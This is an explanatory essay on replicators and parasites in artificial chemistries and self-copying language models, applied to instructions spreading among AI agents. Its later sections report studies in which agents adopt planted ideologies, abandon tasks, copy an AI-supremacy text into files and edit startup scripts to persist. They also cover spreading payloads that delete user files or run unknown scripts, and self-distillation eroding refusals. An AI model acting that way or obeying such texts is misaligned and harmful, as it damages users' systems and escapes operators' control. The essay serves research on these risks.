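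Closed compartments have a similar effect. In the same study's simulated cells, parasites became more harmful inside each cell, but the cells with the worst parasites left no successful descendants. Every surviving cell came from a line whose parasites had stayed mild.

Compartments can help even if they do not reproduce, because some of them contain no parasites. If 1% of programs are parasites and each compartment receives five programs at random, about 95% of compartments start without a parasite (0.99⁵). If each receives 100, only about 37% do, so many more hosts can multiply undisturbed when compartments are small.

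The contents of compartments must also be able to spread, or hosts cannot recolonise the compartments that parasites have emptied. Furubayashi and Ichihashi simulated 6,000 compartments and replaced half of them with empty ones in every cycle. They then mixed the contents by redistributing them between randomly chosen pairs of compartments. More mixing did not always make the outcome worse.

| Mixing events per compartment in each cycle | Outcome |
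|---|---|
| 1/3 | Extinction: hosts spread too slowly to replace those removed |
| 1/2 | Survival: hosts keep reaching empty compartments ahead of the parasites |
| 1 | Extinction after about 60 cycles: parasites reach every compartment with hosts |
| 3 | Survival: a few hosts are separated from the parasites by chance and start again |

At the highest level of mixing, hosts survived only when there were many compartments. With fewer, a host was too unlikely to escape into an empty one. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* reports that laboratory experiments have confirmed that compartments help RNA hosts replicate in the presence of parasites. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be separate memories for separate teams, and the table suggests that the amount of traffic between those memories would matter as much as the separation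 itself.

### When defence changes a shared code

All these defences preserve the hosts by changing them. *Informational parasites in code evolution* (Burgos and Polani, 2015) describes a case in which the hosts' means of communication changes. In its model, agents observe an environment with 16 equally likely states and send one another symbols for those states, using a code that maps states to symbols. The model measures mutual understanding by how much one agent's symbol reveals about the symbol its partner would use, which is at most 4 bits with 16 symbols.

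An evolutionary search first adjusted the codes and the pattern of contacts until mutual understanding reached 3.93 bits. The researchers then added an agent and used the search to make its code as damaging as possible. This parasite was in contact with everyone and used four of the population's most common symbols, but for different states than the other agents did. Mutual understanding fell to 2.55 bits.

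If the other agents could change their contacts, they isolated the parasite. When the researchers let only the codes change, the agents mostly abandoned the symbols the parasite was using and adopted new ones. Mutual understanding recovered to 3.50 bits, but the shared code had drifted. Populations with several synonyms for the same state suffered less initial damage, since the parasite could not corrupt them all at once.

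Unlike Tierra's parasites, this one spreads confusion and does not copy itself. The drift is still relevant to agents that share written instructions. Suppose that harmful messages often begin with "urgent request from the operator", and agents respond by giving that phrase less weight. The defence works, but a real operator who uses the phrase now gets a weaker response. Nobody chose that change, and a test that checked only for the harmful messages would not detect it. No experiment cited here has tested this in language models, but values could drift this way in a population that has resisted its parasites.

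### What would count as a parasite among AI agents

Among AI agents, a parasite would be an instruction or an agent that uses others' compute, memory or trust to get itself copied and does not serve the task. Operators could look for three things:

- **It causes its own copying.** If operators replace the instruction with neutral text of the same length, agents stop passing it on.
- **Other agents bear the cost.** They spend computation on it, give it room in their memory, or follow it because it came from a teammate they trust.
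- **The task gains nothing.** Agents that have the instruction do no better at what the operators want than agents without it.

An injected command that makes an agent leak a password but does not spread is an attack, not a parasite, and a useless note that nobody passes on is just clutter. A parasite need not do direct damage. The Tierra parasite did none, and even a harmless line can displace useful ones when file space is limited. How the task is measured also matters, because the short testing rule would seem useful if operators counted only finished tasks.

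*What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) defines parasitism as a property of reactions between strings, because a string may be a parasite with one partner and a replicator with another. For agents, we likewise have to specify the host and the task before calling an instruction parasitic.

The same self-spreading instruction can benefit one team of agents and be a parasite on another. An example is "Back up the database before you change it, and add this line to every instruction file you can edit." Suppose that reading this line uses 30 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) on every task, and that it saves an average of 200 tokens of repair work on each task that involves the database. An agent then saves more tokens than it uses if more than 15% of its tasks involve the database. A team that uses the database in 60% of its tasks gains an average of 90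 tokens per task, while a documentation team that uses it in 5% of its tasks loses an average of 20.

The line could also become a parasite everywhere. If an agent shortened it to its second half, the advice would be gone but the request to copy would remain. Parasites in Tierra and Stringmol arose in much the same way, from working hosts that lost the function that served others but kept what got them copied. It is uncertain whether the shorter line would spread better. It takes up less space, but agents might be more willing to pass on a line that contains good advice. Researchers could plant both versions among agents, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did with other texts, and compare how well they spread.

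Without waiting for the result, operators can keep the advice about backups, delete the request to copy it, and decide for themselves which teams should have it. Good fixes would then spread more slowly, but a shortened version of the advice would no longer include the request to copy it.

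## Groups of programs that keep rebuilding each other

Removing a line's request to be copied does not stop the line from spreading if something else brings it back. In a ring of notes that prompt one another, the remaining notes can restore a missing one. No note in such a ring copies itself, so a search for self-copying text would miss the ring. Fontana and Buss (1994), in *The Arrival of the Fittest*, describe how groups of this kind formed in AlChemy, their "algorithmic chemistry".

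### A pool of functions

AlChemy's objects are functions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation in which the inputs and outputs of functions are themselves functions. Fontana and Buss usually started with a pool of 1,000 different random functions and repeated these steps:

1. Pick two functions at random and apply the first to the second.
2. Simplify the result as far as possible. Discard it if this takes more than 10,000 steps, since some results never stop changing.
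3. Add the result to the pool and remove one function at random, so that the size of the pool stays the same.

The two functions that met stay in the pool unless chance removes one of them. Every function eventually disappears, so a kind of function lasts only if the pool keeps producing it.

When Fontana and Buss allowed copying, most runs ended with one function that copied itself or a small group of functions that copied each other. The simplest self-copier is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so returns itself when applied to itself. The groups were fragile, and adding a few random functions typically reduced them to a single self-copier.

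Fontana and Buss then banned copying by discarding any result identical to one of the two functions that produced it. The pools settled into groups of functions that produced one another.

The simplest such group contains a function usually called K, which takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first. Given only one input, X, it returns a function that ignores its own input and returns X. In effect, K wraps X in a layer, and applying the resulting function to any input removes the layer.

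- K applied to K gives J, which is K in one layer.
- J applied to J gives K.
- K applied to J gives K in two layers, and so on.

Any one kind of member can restore the whole family. If only copies of K are left, two of them meet and produce J, and the rest of the family follows. If only copies of a function with five layers are left, their meetings strip off one layer at a time until K reappears. Pools often held several families built on this pattern. None had an advantage over the others, and in the long run chance left only one, a case of neutral drift between groups instead of single variants.

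These groups were much sturdier than the groups of copiers. Fontana and Buss typically disturbed them by adding ten copies each of three new functions, which sometimes added members to a group but never destroyed one. Allowing copying again after a group had formed usually left it intact. Groups could also form without a total ban on copying, since accepting only 75% of copies typically gave them enough time. In one run, parasites had a similar effect. Part of a copier's activity went into copying functions that did not copy it back, and a self-maintaining group formed around them.

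Fontana and Buss stress that natural selection played no part in forming these groups, because the groups do not reproduce. But *First Steps towards Categorical Algebraic Artificial Chemistry* (Pratt-Johns, St. Clere Smithe and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to selection pressure. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Random removal favours functions that others keep producing, so their formation still counts as selected change.

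### Closure and self-maintenance

*Chemical organization theory* (Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio, 2018) turned these observations into definitions that apply to any system of reactions. The definitions concern a set *S* of kinds of object.

- *S* is **closed** if every reaction that needs only members of *S* produces only members of *S*.
- *S* is **self-maintaining** if reactions within *S* also produce every member that reactions within *S* use up.

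A set with both properties can still die out. Suppose *a* turns into *b*, *b* turns into *a*, and both also decay. The set {*a*, *b*} is closed, and each member produces the other, but each conversion uses up one object to make another, so decay eventually empties the system. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio therefore define an organisation more strictly. It must be closed, and there must be some combination of reaction rates at which every possible reaction runs and no member declines overall.

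Functions in AlChemy act as catalysts, so producing something does not use them up, and they disappear only through random removal. This allows a simpler test for an organisation in such systems. The set must be closed, and its members must produce every member of the set. Organisational closure here means meeting both conditions, so "closed" alone refers only to the first.

### A worked example with three agents

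In a hypothetical example, a shared workspace has many slots for instruction files. Each agent starts from the file in one slot, and operators sometimes blank a slot. Agents that start from file A (type A) fill blank slots with file B, type B agents fill them with file C, and type C agents fill them with file A.

A writes B, B writes C, and C writes A, so one survivor of any kind restores the set. For example, if operators remove every A and B, C writes A, and the new A writes B.

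Now let A sometimes write a fourth file, D, which leads its agent to write nothing.

| Set | Closed? | Do members produce every member? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | No, B writes C | No, neither writes A |
| A, B, C, before A writes D | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, C, once A also writes D | No, A writes D | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes, it writes nothing | No |

The organisation now has four members, but D rebuilds none of the others, and A soon replaces any D that operators delete. Fontana and Buss call the smallest self-maintaining part of an organisation its center, which here consists of A, B and C. D takes up room, but it is a by-product and not strictly a parasite, since it does nothing to get itself written.

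The definitions show which sets can last, but whether a set does last depends on speed. Let *x* be the share of slots that A, B and C fill between them, before D appears. Each member writes at rate *r* when all other slots are blank, and more slowly as blanks become scarce. Operators blank each slot at rate *d*. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x* [*r*(1 − *x*) − *d*].

If *d* is at least as large as *r*, the group dies out. Otherwise it settles at a fraction 1 − *d*/*r* of the slots. If each program writes one file per day and the operators blank each slot every five days on average, then *r* = 1 and *d* = 0.2, so the group fills 80% of the slots however long the operators continue.

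If A spends half its writing on D, the share of A, B and C falls to about 59%, and D takes about 15%. The blanking rate needed to wipe out the group also falls, from 1 to about 0.79 per day, because half of A's writing no longer renews the ring.

### What happened when researchers ran AlChemy again

In Fontana and Buss, in *What would be conserved if `the tape were played twice'?*|

Three results are presented as ones to expect whenever the process starts over. Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, using the original code, lightly adapted to run on modern computers.

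| Expected result | Outcome of the re-run |
|---|---|
| Self-copiers arise if copying is allowed | Many of 1,000 runs ended with only a few kinds of function, but some kept tens or hundreds |
| Self-maintaining groups arise if copying is inhibited | Yes, with the original way of generating random functions |
| Groups can combine into larger ones | About 5% of 455 pairs coexisted |

Mathis and colleagues' most surprising result, in the first row, is that complex, stable groups sometimes form without a ban on copying. This weakens the objection in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) that AlChemy reached each level of organisation only after outside intervention.

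They also tried to destroy 50 of the resulting pools by replacing part of each with identity functions. Some pools collapsed when 90% of their functions were replaced, but most did not. One reason is that an identity function copies whatever it acts on, including surviving members of the group. But after such a large disturbance, the surviving group often bore little resemblance to the original.

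When Mathis and colleagues made a smaller disturbance, replacing ten functions at random, some groups returned to almost exactly their earlier membership, and others drifted to a different one. So not every group repairs itself as strongly as the K family does.

The second result depends on how the random starting functions are generated. When the researchers used another method, pools quickly filled with identity functions even though copying was banned, because other functions kept producing them. Once identity functions were common, most meetings had no effect.

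Combining groups was hardest. In about 68% of pairs the final pool resembled neither group, and in about 27% one group displaced the other. Fontana and Buss had already reported that combination often fails, though it was easier when they changed the rules for interactions between the groups. Mathis and colleagues did not change those rules. Successful combinations depended on "glue", functions that neither group produces alone and that help produce members of both. In one of the original runs, a group repeatedly disappeared completely and the other group and the glue recreated it, until it vanished for good.

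### Steering the pool from inside

Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025), in *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, asked whether a pool could favour useful functions without an outside program to score them. They added "amplifiers", functions that contain a test. An amplifier applied to a function *f* returns copies of *f* if *f* passes the test, and otherwise returns itself.

One test checked whether a function adds one to a given number. Pools that started with three basic functions and these amplifiers reliably produced the add-one function and multiplied it. A function for general addition appeared only once in 1,000 pools with the same three starting functions, and it vanished before anything amplified it. It became much more common when the researchers supplied a fourth function that turns add-one into addition.

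The amplifiers also multiplied "tricksters", functions that pass a test without doing the task. For example, a function that always returns 5 passes a test that checks only 2 + 3. Vimal and colleagues added rules to exclude the most obvious tricksters. Random removal kept reducing the number of amplifiers, so they also had to add new ones every 100,000 collisions. Selection happened inside the pool but relied on tests added from outside. A reviewing agent that copies notes it approves into other agents' files would act much like an amplifier, and could spread notes that pass its review without being good.

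### Applying prompts to one another

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues at LMU Munich replaced the functions with pieces of text and used language models to carry out the reactions. They used three small open models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), TinyDolphin (1.1 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

In the "monologue" setup, a model received its last output as its next prompt. The researchers counted a text as self-replicating if it recurred at least four times at a constant interval. Qwen reached this point after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21. Mistral took 191 on average and often escaped repeating patterns. It tended to keep the meaning but change the words, for example from "essential" to "vital".

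In the "soup" setup, a randomly chosen model rewrote one prompt from a small population, with one or more of the others as context, and the result replaced the old prompt. With five prompts and the two smallest models, the texts converged on the same content, such as offers of help, but kept differing by about two characters because TinyDolphin put a space at the start and Qwen removed spaces and added a line break. A soup with all three models began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages and ended with comments on faulty web-page code.

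Exact text replicated in monologues, mainly with the two smaller models, while in the soup mostly the content persisted. Even exact repetition is weaker evidence of self-replication than it seems. TinyDolphin arrived at "I'm here to help!" from a string of random characters. If a model produces such a sentence in response to almost anything, the sentence recurs because of the model's tendencies, and the previous copy contributes little. Feeding the model unrelated text at the same point would show whether the previous copy matters. Stenzel and colleagues also did not test for closure, for instance by deleting one text and checking whether the others brought it back. The models had no tools or files, so they were not agents in the full sense.

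### Why correcting one agent may not be enough

In the A-B-C example, suppose that D contains an instruction for agents to skip the full test suite. Operators who inspect the files will notice D first because it does the visible harm, but if they delete it, it will come back as long as A remains. Deleting every copy of A also fails, because C writes it again. A and C may each look harmless when read separately.

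Partial clean-ups are also less effective than they appear. Suppose A, B and C fill 12 slots, and operators have a 90% chance of finding and blanking each one. The chance that they catch all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%. In the other 72% of cases, at least one file survives, which is enough to rebuild the group.

Operators could break the ring without resetting the whole population by setting a permission that stops agents with C from writing A and that the agents cannot change. As operators blanked slots, the existing copies of A would disappear, followed by B and C. The block would fail if A had another source, such as B. Editing C so that agents with it no longer write A would not last, because B would keep writing the old version of C into blank slots.

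The idea of analysing agents this way goes back at least to *Reaction Networks as a Formal Mechanism to…* (2005), which proposed chemical organisation theory as a tool for building and studying multi-agent systems. Researchers have demonstrated closure in AlChemy but have only inferred it in populations of AI agents. Agents at OpenAI re-established a message board after it was cleared, but restoration alone does not show closure, because a single agent that remembers a text can also put it back.

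Unlike functions, agents may also reword what they write. A ring survives rewording only if enough of the new versions still lead to the next file. If 90% of them do, all three steps in the A-B-C group succeed about 73% of the time. That would slow the group but not necessarily stop it. It could still grow from a few survivors as long as operators blanked each slot less than 0.9 times a day.

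## What is kept and what is lost when language models reproduce

A ring of instruction files can survive some rewording because the model writing them stays the same. When models produce new models, a copying error can also damage the ability to copy. Hintze studied this in November 2026 with small language models that write the training text for their offspring. Most of the models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters (individual weights), so Hintze could train each offspring from scratch.

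### A text that trains the model that copies it

In the main experiments, each replicator consists of a text, its genome, and a model that has memorised that text. The genome is also a Python program. A surrounding program called "the box" takes it through a cycle:

1. The box runs the genome, which writes a training program.
2. The training program creates a new model and trains it to recite the genome.
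3. The box gives the model the prompt "Let there be life!" and draws its answer one byte at a time, at random, using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible byte.
4. The answer becomes the offspring's genome, and the box runs it in turn.

The draws are random, so the model sometimes produces a wrong byte. These sampling errors are the mutations. A model that has memorised its genome well makes few of these errors, so copy fidelity depends on how well the training program works. The box never repairs a genome, and it prevents replicators from reading one another's files.

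Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first ancestor, which is 1,791 bytes long. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies (14, 15 and 14 in the three generations). The other 17 had errors that broke the program. In one of them, the new model was fine but had a file name that the box does not look for.

Errors can also be harmless. When the ancestor carried an extra 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores, one offspring had "evs." in place of "ever". All 20 of its offspring inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

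### How many errors a lineage can bear

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen described a limit on how much information a population can maintain when copying is imperfect. Let *Q* be the copy fidelity of the original text, and let *s* be its selective advantage, meaning the number of offspring it leaves for each one that a damaged version leaves. The original persists only if

*Q* × *s* > 1.

For every offspring of a damaged version, the original leaves *s* offspring, of which *Qs* are intact. If *Qs* is less than 1, the damaged versions' share of the population grows in every generation, even though each reproduces more slowly. This assumes that errors almost never restore the original. For example, an original with a twofold advantage and a fidelity of 72% has *Qs* = 1.44 and persists at about 44% of the population. With a fidelity of 40%, *Qs* is 0.8 and the original disappears.

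*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes this error threshold from an extinction threshold. At the error threshold, a damaged version replaces the original and the population survives, whereas at the extinction threshold even the best version no longer replaces itself. The extinction threshold applies to the 1,791-byte ancestor because its damaged offspring leave no descendants that could replace it. The calculation is the same, with the number of offspring in place of *s*.

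The ancestor's fidelity is 43/60, or about 72%, so it needs more than 1/0.72 ≈ 1.4 offspring on average. A text ten times as long, with the same error rate per byte, would have to get ten stretches right, each as long as the ancestor, so its fidelity would be only 0.717¹⁰, or about 3.6%.

| Length of the text | Exact copies | Offspring needed to persist | Exact copies expected among 20 offspring |
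|---|---|---|---|
| 1,791 bytes | 72% | More than 1.4 | 14 |
| 17,910 bytes | 3.6% | More than 28 | 0.7 |

With 20 offspring per generation, the short text would spread and the long one would die out. If damaged versions could survive and compete, the long text would need a 28-fold advantage over them.

Biologists have disagreed about whether an error threshold exists when some mutations are lethal. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, noted that most models of the threshold leave out lethal mutations, and cited a proof that including them removes the threshold. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof relies on a model in which all genotypes form a single chain and each can mutate only into its neighbours. When they allowed mutations anywhere in a sequence, a high share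 of lethal mutations could even create a threshold. The extinction threshold in the table holds whichever side is right.

### Selection for better copying

Selection can lower the error rate per byte. To show this, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, whose offspring were exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Its genome had 48 short lines that set the size of its model and how it trained. Errors in these lines changed the settings without breaking the program.

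Each replicator could use 40 trillion computing operations. Training its own model took some of these, and producing each offspring took one trillion of the rest. The ancestor could produce 24 offspring, of which only about 1.3 would be exact copies, so it was barely above the extinction threshold. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 replicators worked.

Then two lucky errors spread through the population. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two of the settings lines. The first made the model slightly wider, and a replicator with it produced 21 offspring, 12 of them exact copies. The second raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, and a replicator with both errors produced 25 offspring, 21 of them exact copies. After 16 generations, average copy fidelity had reached 92%, and all 88 working replicators carried both errors.

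### When selection rewards only speed

An earlier run started from the same poor copier but chose parents by how quickly they trained their models, regardless of whether their offspring worked. One variant had lost its settings lines and barely trained its model, which made it extremely fast. In generation 17 it supplied 99 of the 100 parents. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

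The variant resembles a parasite because it dropped the demanding work of copying properly and displaced replicators that still did it. Sol Spiegelman's group saw a similar loss in the 1960s, when they let the RNA of a virus multiply in test tubes and repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. According to *Viruses and Evolution*, the RNA shrank from 4,217 to 218 nucleotides, the units of its sequence, in 74 generations. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that it lost all three of its genes but kept the site that the copying enzyme recognises. The researchers supplied that enzyme in every tube, so the shortened RNA could keep multiplying.

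The parasites in Tierra borrowed a host's copying routine, and the parasitic RNA in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* uses a host's copying enzyme. The fast variant could not borrow the ability to copy because each model in the box has to write its own offspring, so more working neighbours would not have helped it reproduce. It spread only because the experiment assigned parenthood by speed, and its inability to copy became apparent one generation too late. Counting grandchildren would have exposed the problem because a line that cannot copy itself has none.

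A developer who chooses models by how quickly they finish tasks could make a similar mistake if the damage appears only in the models that those models later produce.

### What three long lineages kept

To see what happens to content that selection ignores, Hintze followed three single lineages, each with different material in its genome.

The first carried an abridged version of Ambrose Bierce's short story *Moxon's Master* in its comments. The second carried 100 questions with answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", and trained its model to answer them. In both, selection favoured copying that was accurate and used few resources, regardless of the story or the answers.

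The third carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The controller was a row of 64 letters, each giving the agent's move in one situation. Selection favoured high game scores regardless of the resources used for copying, although a parent still needed at least one working offspring.

| Lineage | What improved | What decayed |
|---|---|---|
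| Story, 300 steps | The cost of a copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion operations | The story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and moved steadily away from its original meaning |
| Facts, 300 steps | Nothing | 26 of the 100 fact lines changed, and correct answers fell from 100 to 84 |
| Controller, 107 steps | The score rose from 47.5% to 100% | The cost of a copy doubled, and the code that varied the controller lost three of its twelve letters |

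The third lineage adapted so quickly because its training program was designed to vary only the 64 letters. An offspring differed from its parent in about four of them, and 16 of 20 offspring matched their parent in the rest of the genome. Without this variation, a model that had memorised its genome would seldom have tried a new controller.

Eigen's condition explains the losses. If nothing checks a passage, a damaged version does as well as an intact one, so *s* = 1 and *Q* × *s* is below 1 unless copying is perfect. In the second lineage, each fact line had roughly a 0.1% chance of changing per step. At that rate, half the lines would change within about 690 steps. Behaviour decayed more slowly than text because at least ten of the damaged lines still led to the right answer.

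The story is a less clear example of neutral drift. Shorter genomes take fewer resources to copy, and resource use counted in that lineage, so selection may have favoured the two deletions that removed much of the story. Unchecked material can therefore disappear faster than it would through copying errors alone if keeping it uses resources that selection rewards saving. Each lineage ran only once, so the rates could easily differ in another run.

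A value can decay if no selection step checks for it. For example, a developer might test every new model in a lineage for coding skill but never test whether it asks permission before deleting files. If each copy has a 99% chance of preserving that habit and nothing restores it, only about 37% of such lineages still have it after 100 generations. The loss could be faster if asking permission slows the model down on the coding test.

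### Copying the weights

Copying a weight file exactly would avoid these losses, but once a single model has displaced the rest, selection has no differences left to act on, so evolution stops. Exact copying also preserves any bad values the model has.

Hintze also tested weights that change a little in each copy. The weights were now the genome, and the model's output was a program that copied them, changed a few at random and saved the result. The output also contained a controller for the block game. Making a copy took almost no compute because it required no training.

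Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The average game score rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because errors that broke the copying program accumulated faster than selection removed them. Even at the lowest rate, the share of working replicators fell from about 90% to 75%.

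Another 12 populations at the highest rate stopped changing. In each, nearly every replicator had acquired the same two characters in the line of code that altered the weights. These characters turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program kept copying itself but no longer introduced changes. Such a replicator has an advantage because none of its offspring are broken. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which every child identical to its parent had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

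Random changes to the weights affected both the copying program and the controller, and the copying program took up most of the text. The third long lineage had avoided this problem by limiting deliberate variation to the controller.

### Teaching a child from samples

A large model cannot fit everything it has learned into a text that it recites, but it can generate text and train a new model on it. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters. The child had the same architecture but started with random weights. It learned to match the parent's predictions on text the parent generated, and also trained repeatedly on the 14,258-byte genome that contained the code for the process.

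| Test | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies of the genome | (not given) | 13 of 16, of which 11 were exact |
| Factual questions answered | 79 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Easy programming tasks passed | 81% of attempts | 39% |
| Hard programming tasks passed | 34% of attempts | None |

On seven standard benchmarks, the child recovered about 36% of the parent's margin over guessing. It could recall half of the facts that the parent was surest of, but only a quarter of the others.

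The genome was copied exactly much more often than the earlier calculation would suggest. It is about eight times as long as the 1,791-byte ancestor, so at the same error rate per byte only about 7% of copies would be exact, but 11 of 16 (69%) were. The error threshold therefore does not set a fixed limit on length, because a model can copy a much longer text if it has memorised that text thoroughly.

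Making this child took about two days on a rented H200 processor, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would retain about two thirds of its parent's knowledge and take 10 to 16 days to train. Training 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. The measurements cover only one generation in detail. One child's genome produced a grandchild, but that grandchild, trained on just 100 million tokens, had no working offspring.

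Model size is another obstacle. When Hintze asked other language models to write a self-replicating genome, five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller models run locally succeeded. The smallest successful model was 45 times the size of the one that already took a lot of resources to copy by teaching.

### Do larger models lose what nobody checks?

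Part of the argument applies well to larger models. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained successive language models partly or wholly on text from their predecessors. For simple models based on counts of three-word sequences, neutral drift predicted the loss of rare words almost exactly. After 12 generations without new human text, a lineage that began with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* kept 20% of its rare words. When 10% of each generation's training text came fresh from the book, it kept 49%.

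A lineage of OPT-125m models (125 million parameters) kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Each generation started from the original pre-trained weights, and Le interprets these weights as a reserve that copying errors cannot affect. When each model instead inherited its predecessor's weights, the lineage became worse at predicting rare words in text written after OPT's pre-training.

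Inheriting weights helped in another experiment, in which models learned which cities 2,000 fictional people lived in. When 30% of the text in each generation was fresh, models that inherited weights recalled 65% of the facts, compared with 19% for models that restarted, because each generation could add to what the last had learned. Knowledge can therefore persist without a selection step that tests it, if enough correct information keeps arriving from outside.

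Factors other than rarity also determine what gets lost. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) found that when models train on their own output, features of language decay at different rates, and that a feature's structural depth predicts its rate of decay but its frequency does not. A developer could therefore not identify the values most likely to be lost just by looking for the ones that come up least often.

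The evidence most relevant to values comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). Its experiments used Qwen3 and Phi-4, each with 14 billion parameters, which makes them roughly 12,000 times the size of the largest of Hintze's small replicators. In the main version of the procedure, a model answers a request with a short extra cue in its prompt and is then trained to be more likely to give that answer without the cue. The updated model produces the answers for the next round.

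The researchers used the cue "Excellent" and 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models declined or answered safely. Over repeated rounds, the models began to comply with harmful requests they had not trained on. On a standard set of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. These figures come from the rounds with the most harmful behaviour and exclude models that had started to write nonsense. The models still performed as well in mathematics and instruction-following, so a developer who tested only those skills would have missed the change.

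Neither the cue "Do not help with my request" nor training on randomly generated harmless requests caused such a rise, so it was not neutral drift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that "Excellent" slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift. The effect grew with model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so greater size did not make refusals more secure. For values, a small, steady push that nobody notices may therefore be a larger risk than random copying errors.

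*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data is harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined in every model it tested after training on self-generated data.

But some traits persist without anyone selecting them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden harmful behaviours survived later safety training. It also cites work on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. A model that prefers owls, for example, can pass on that preference through sequences of numbers. A value that nobody checks may therefore decay, persist or spread to other models, and a developer can tell which only by measuring it separately from skill.

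Hintze's small replicators show the effect of selection clearly because a story or a fact occupies its own lines and can change without affecting much else. In a large model, the same weights support many behaviours, so selection for one may also preserve or damage another. A more direct test would use large models that inherit both weights and training data, vary the data, and train further on it, with selection on one value but not on another. Hintze proposed this kind of inheritance but did not test it.

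## Text that gets agents to pass it on

An agent can give another agent a new goal in a single message, whereas Hintze's replicators have to train a new model to pass something on. If the message also includes a request to pass the goal on, the goal may spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how far such texts spread. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads agents that adopt it to transmit it to others.

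Self-copying prompts go back at least to October 2024, when Lee and Tiwari described them in *Prompt Infection*. Theirs were prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads. Papadopoulos and colleagues group them with attacks that spread through shared memory, where the software itself copies incoming text by storing it word for word. In *Mind Viruses*, agents receive an ordinary message, which spreads only if they are persuaded to write it down and later pass it on.

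### Six agents on a shared project

One experiment put six agents in a shared workspace with a coding project to finish and gave each agent 30 turns. Each took tasks from a common queue, kept a private memory file and could send direct messages. The researchers planted a text in the standing instructions of one agent, which could only send messages.

The texts promoted whale welfare, AI welfare, AI supremacy over humans, or the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany). The researchers treated the first two as benign and the others as harmful. To find texts that spread, they had the language model Kimi K2.5 rewrite a pool of candidates, usually for nine generations, guided by each candidate's results in four trials.

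At the end of a session, each agent was told that its context was about to be wiped and had one more turn to save what it considered important. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1, while an agent had to take up the cause to score 3, for instance by proposing its own conservation measures.

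Harmful texts generally spread less well than benign ones, and spread depended heavily on the shape of the network. When the planted agent could message all five teammates, many of them adopted its ideology. When it could message only one, which could then message the other four, adoption was low because that teammate usually didn't pass the ideology on. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came from one persistent agent writing to everybody. This is a reason to worry about a compromised agent, but only weak evidence that an ideology will keep spreading from one agent to the next.

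Adoption changed what some agents worked on. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to interpret whale calls. Some Gemini 3 Flash agents with the AI supremacy text dropped their tasks, wrote programs that copied the text into other files, and edited a startup script so that the text would persist. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a request to the cloud service that hosted its workspace.

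### A chain of agents that keep only their files

The second experiment removed the persistent sender. Each agent had its own isolated computer and met one other agent in a session of ten turns each. The software then erased the conversation, so only the agents' files survived. At the start of every session, the software loaded one of these files, SOUL.md, into the agent's prompt. By default, SOUL.md contained the standard text from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

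The researchers planted a text in one agent's SOUL.md and let that agent meet a fixed number of fresh agents in parallel. A language model then read each conversation and the changed files. A fresh agent counted as infected if the model judged that its files reflected the text and would probably lead it to spread the text in its next session. The next round had the same number of meetings with fresh agents, divided among the infected agents. If there were 20 meetings per round and four infected agents, each would have five. The share of meetings that end in infection estimates the chance of transmission.

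Some of the texts in this experiment asked for an action instead of promoting an ideology. The four actions were

- creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency;
- secretly changing the commands that save versions of code, so that they mark every saved file;
- deleting files from the user's home folder;
- running an installation script from an unknown source.

The researchers found a version of each that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The usual search failed for the deletion text, but Claude Opus 4.6 found a version by reading the transcripts and revising one text at a time. A text that asked agents to leak secrets never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

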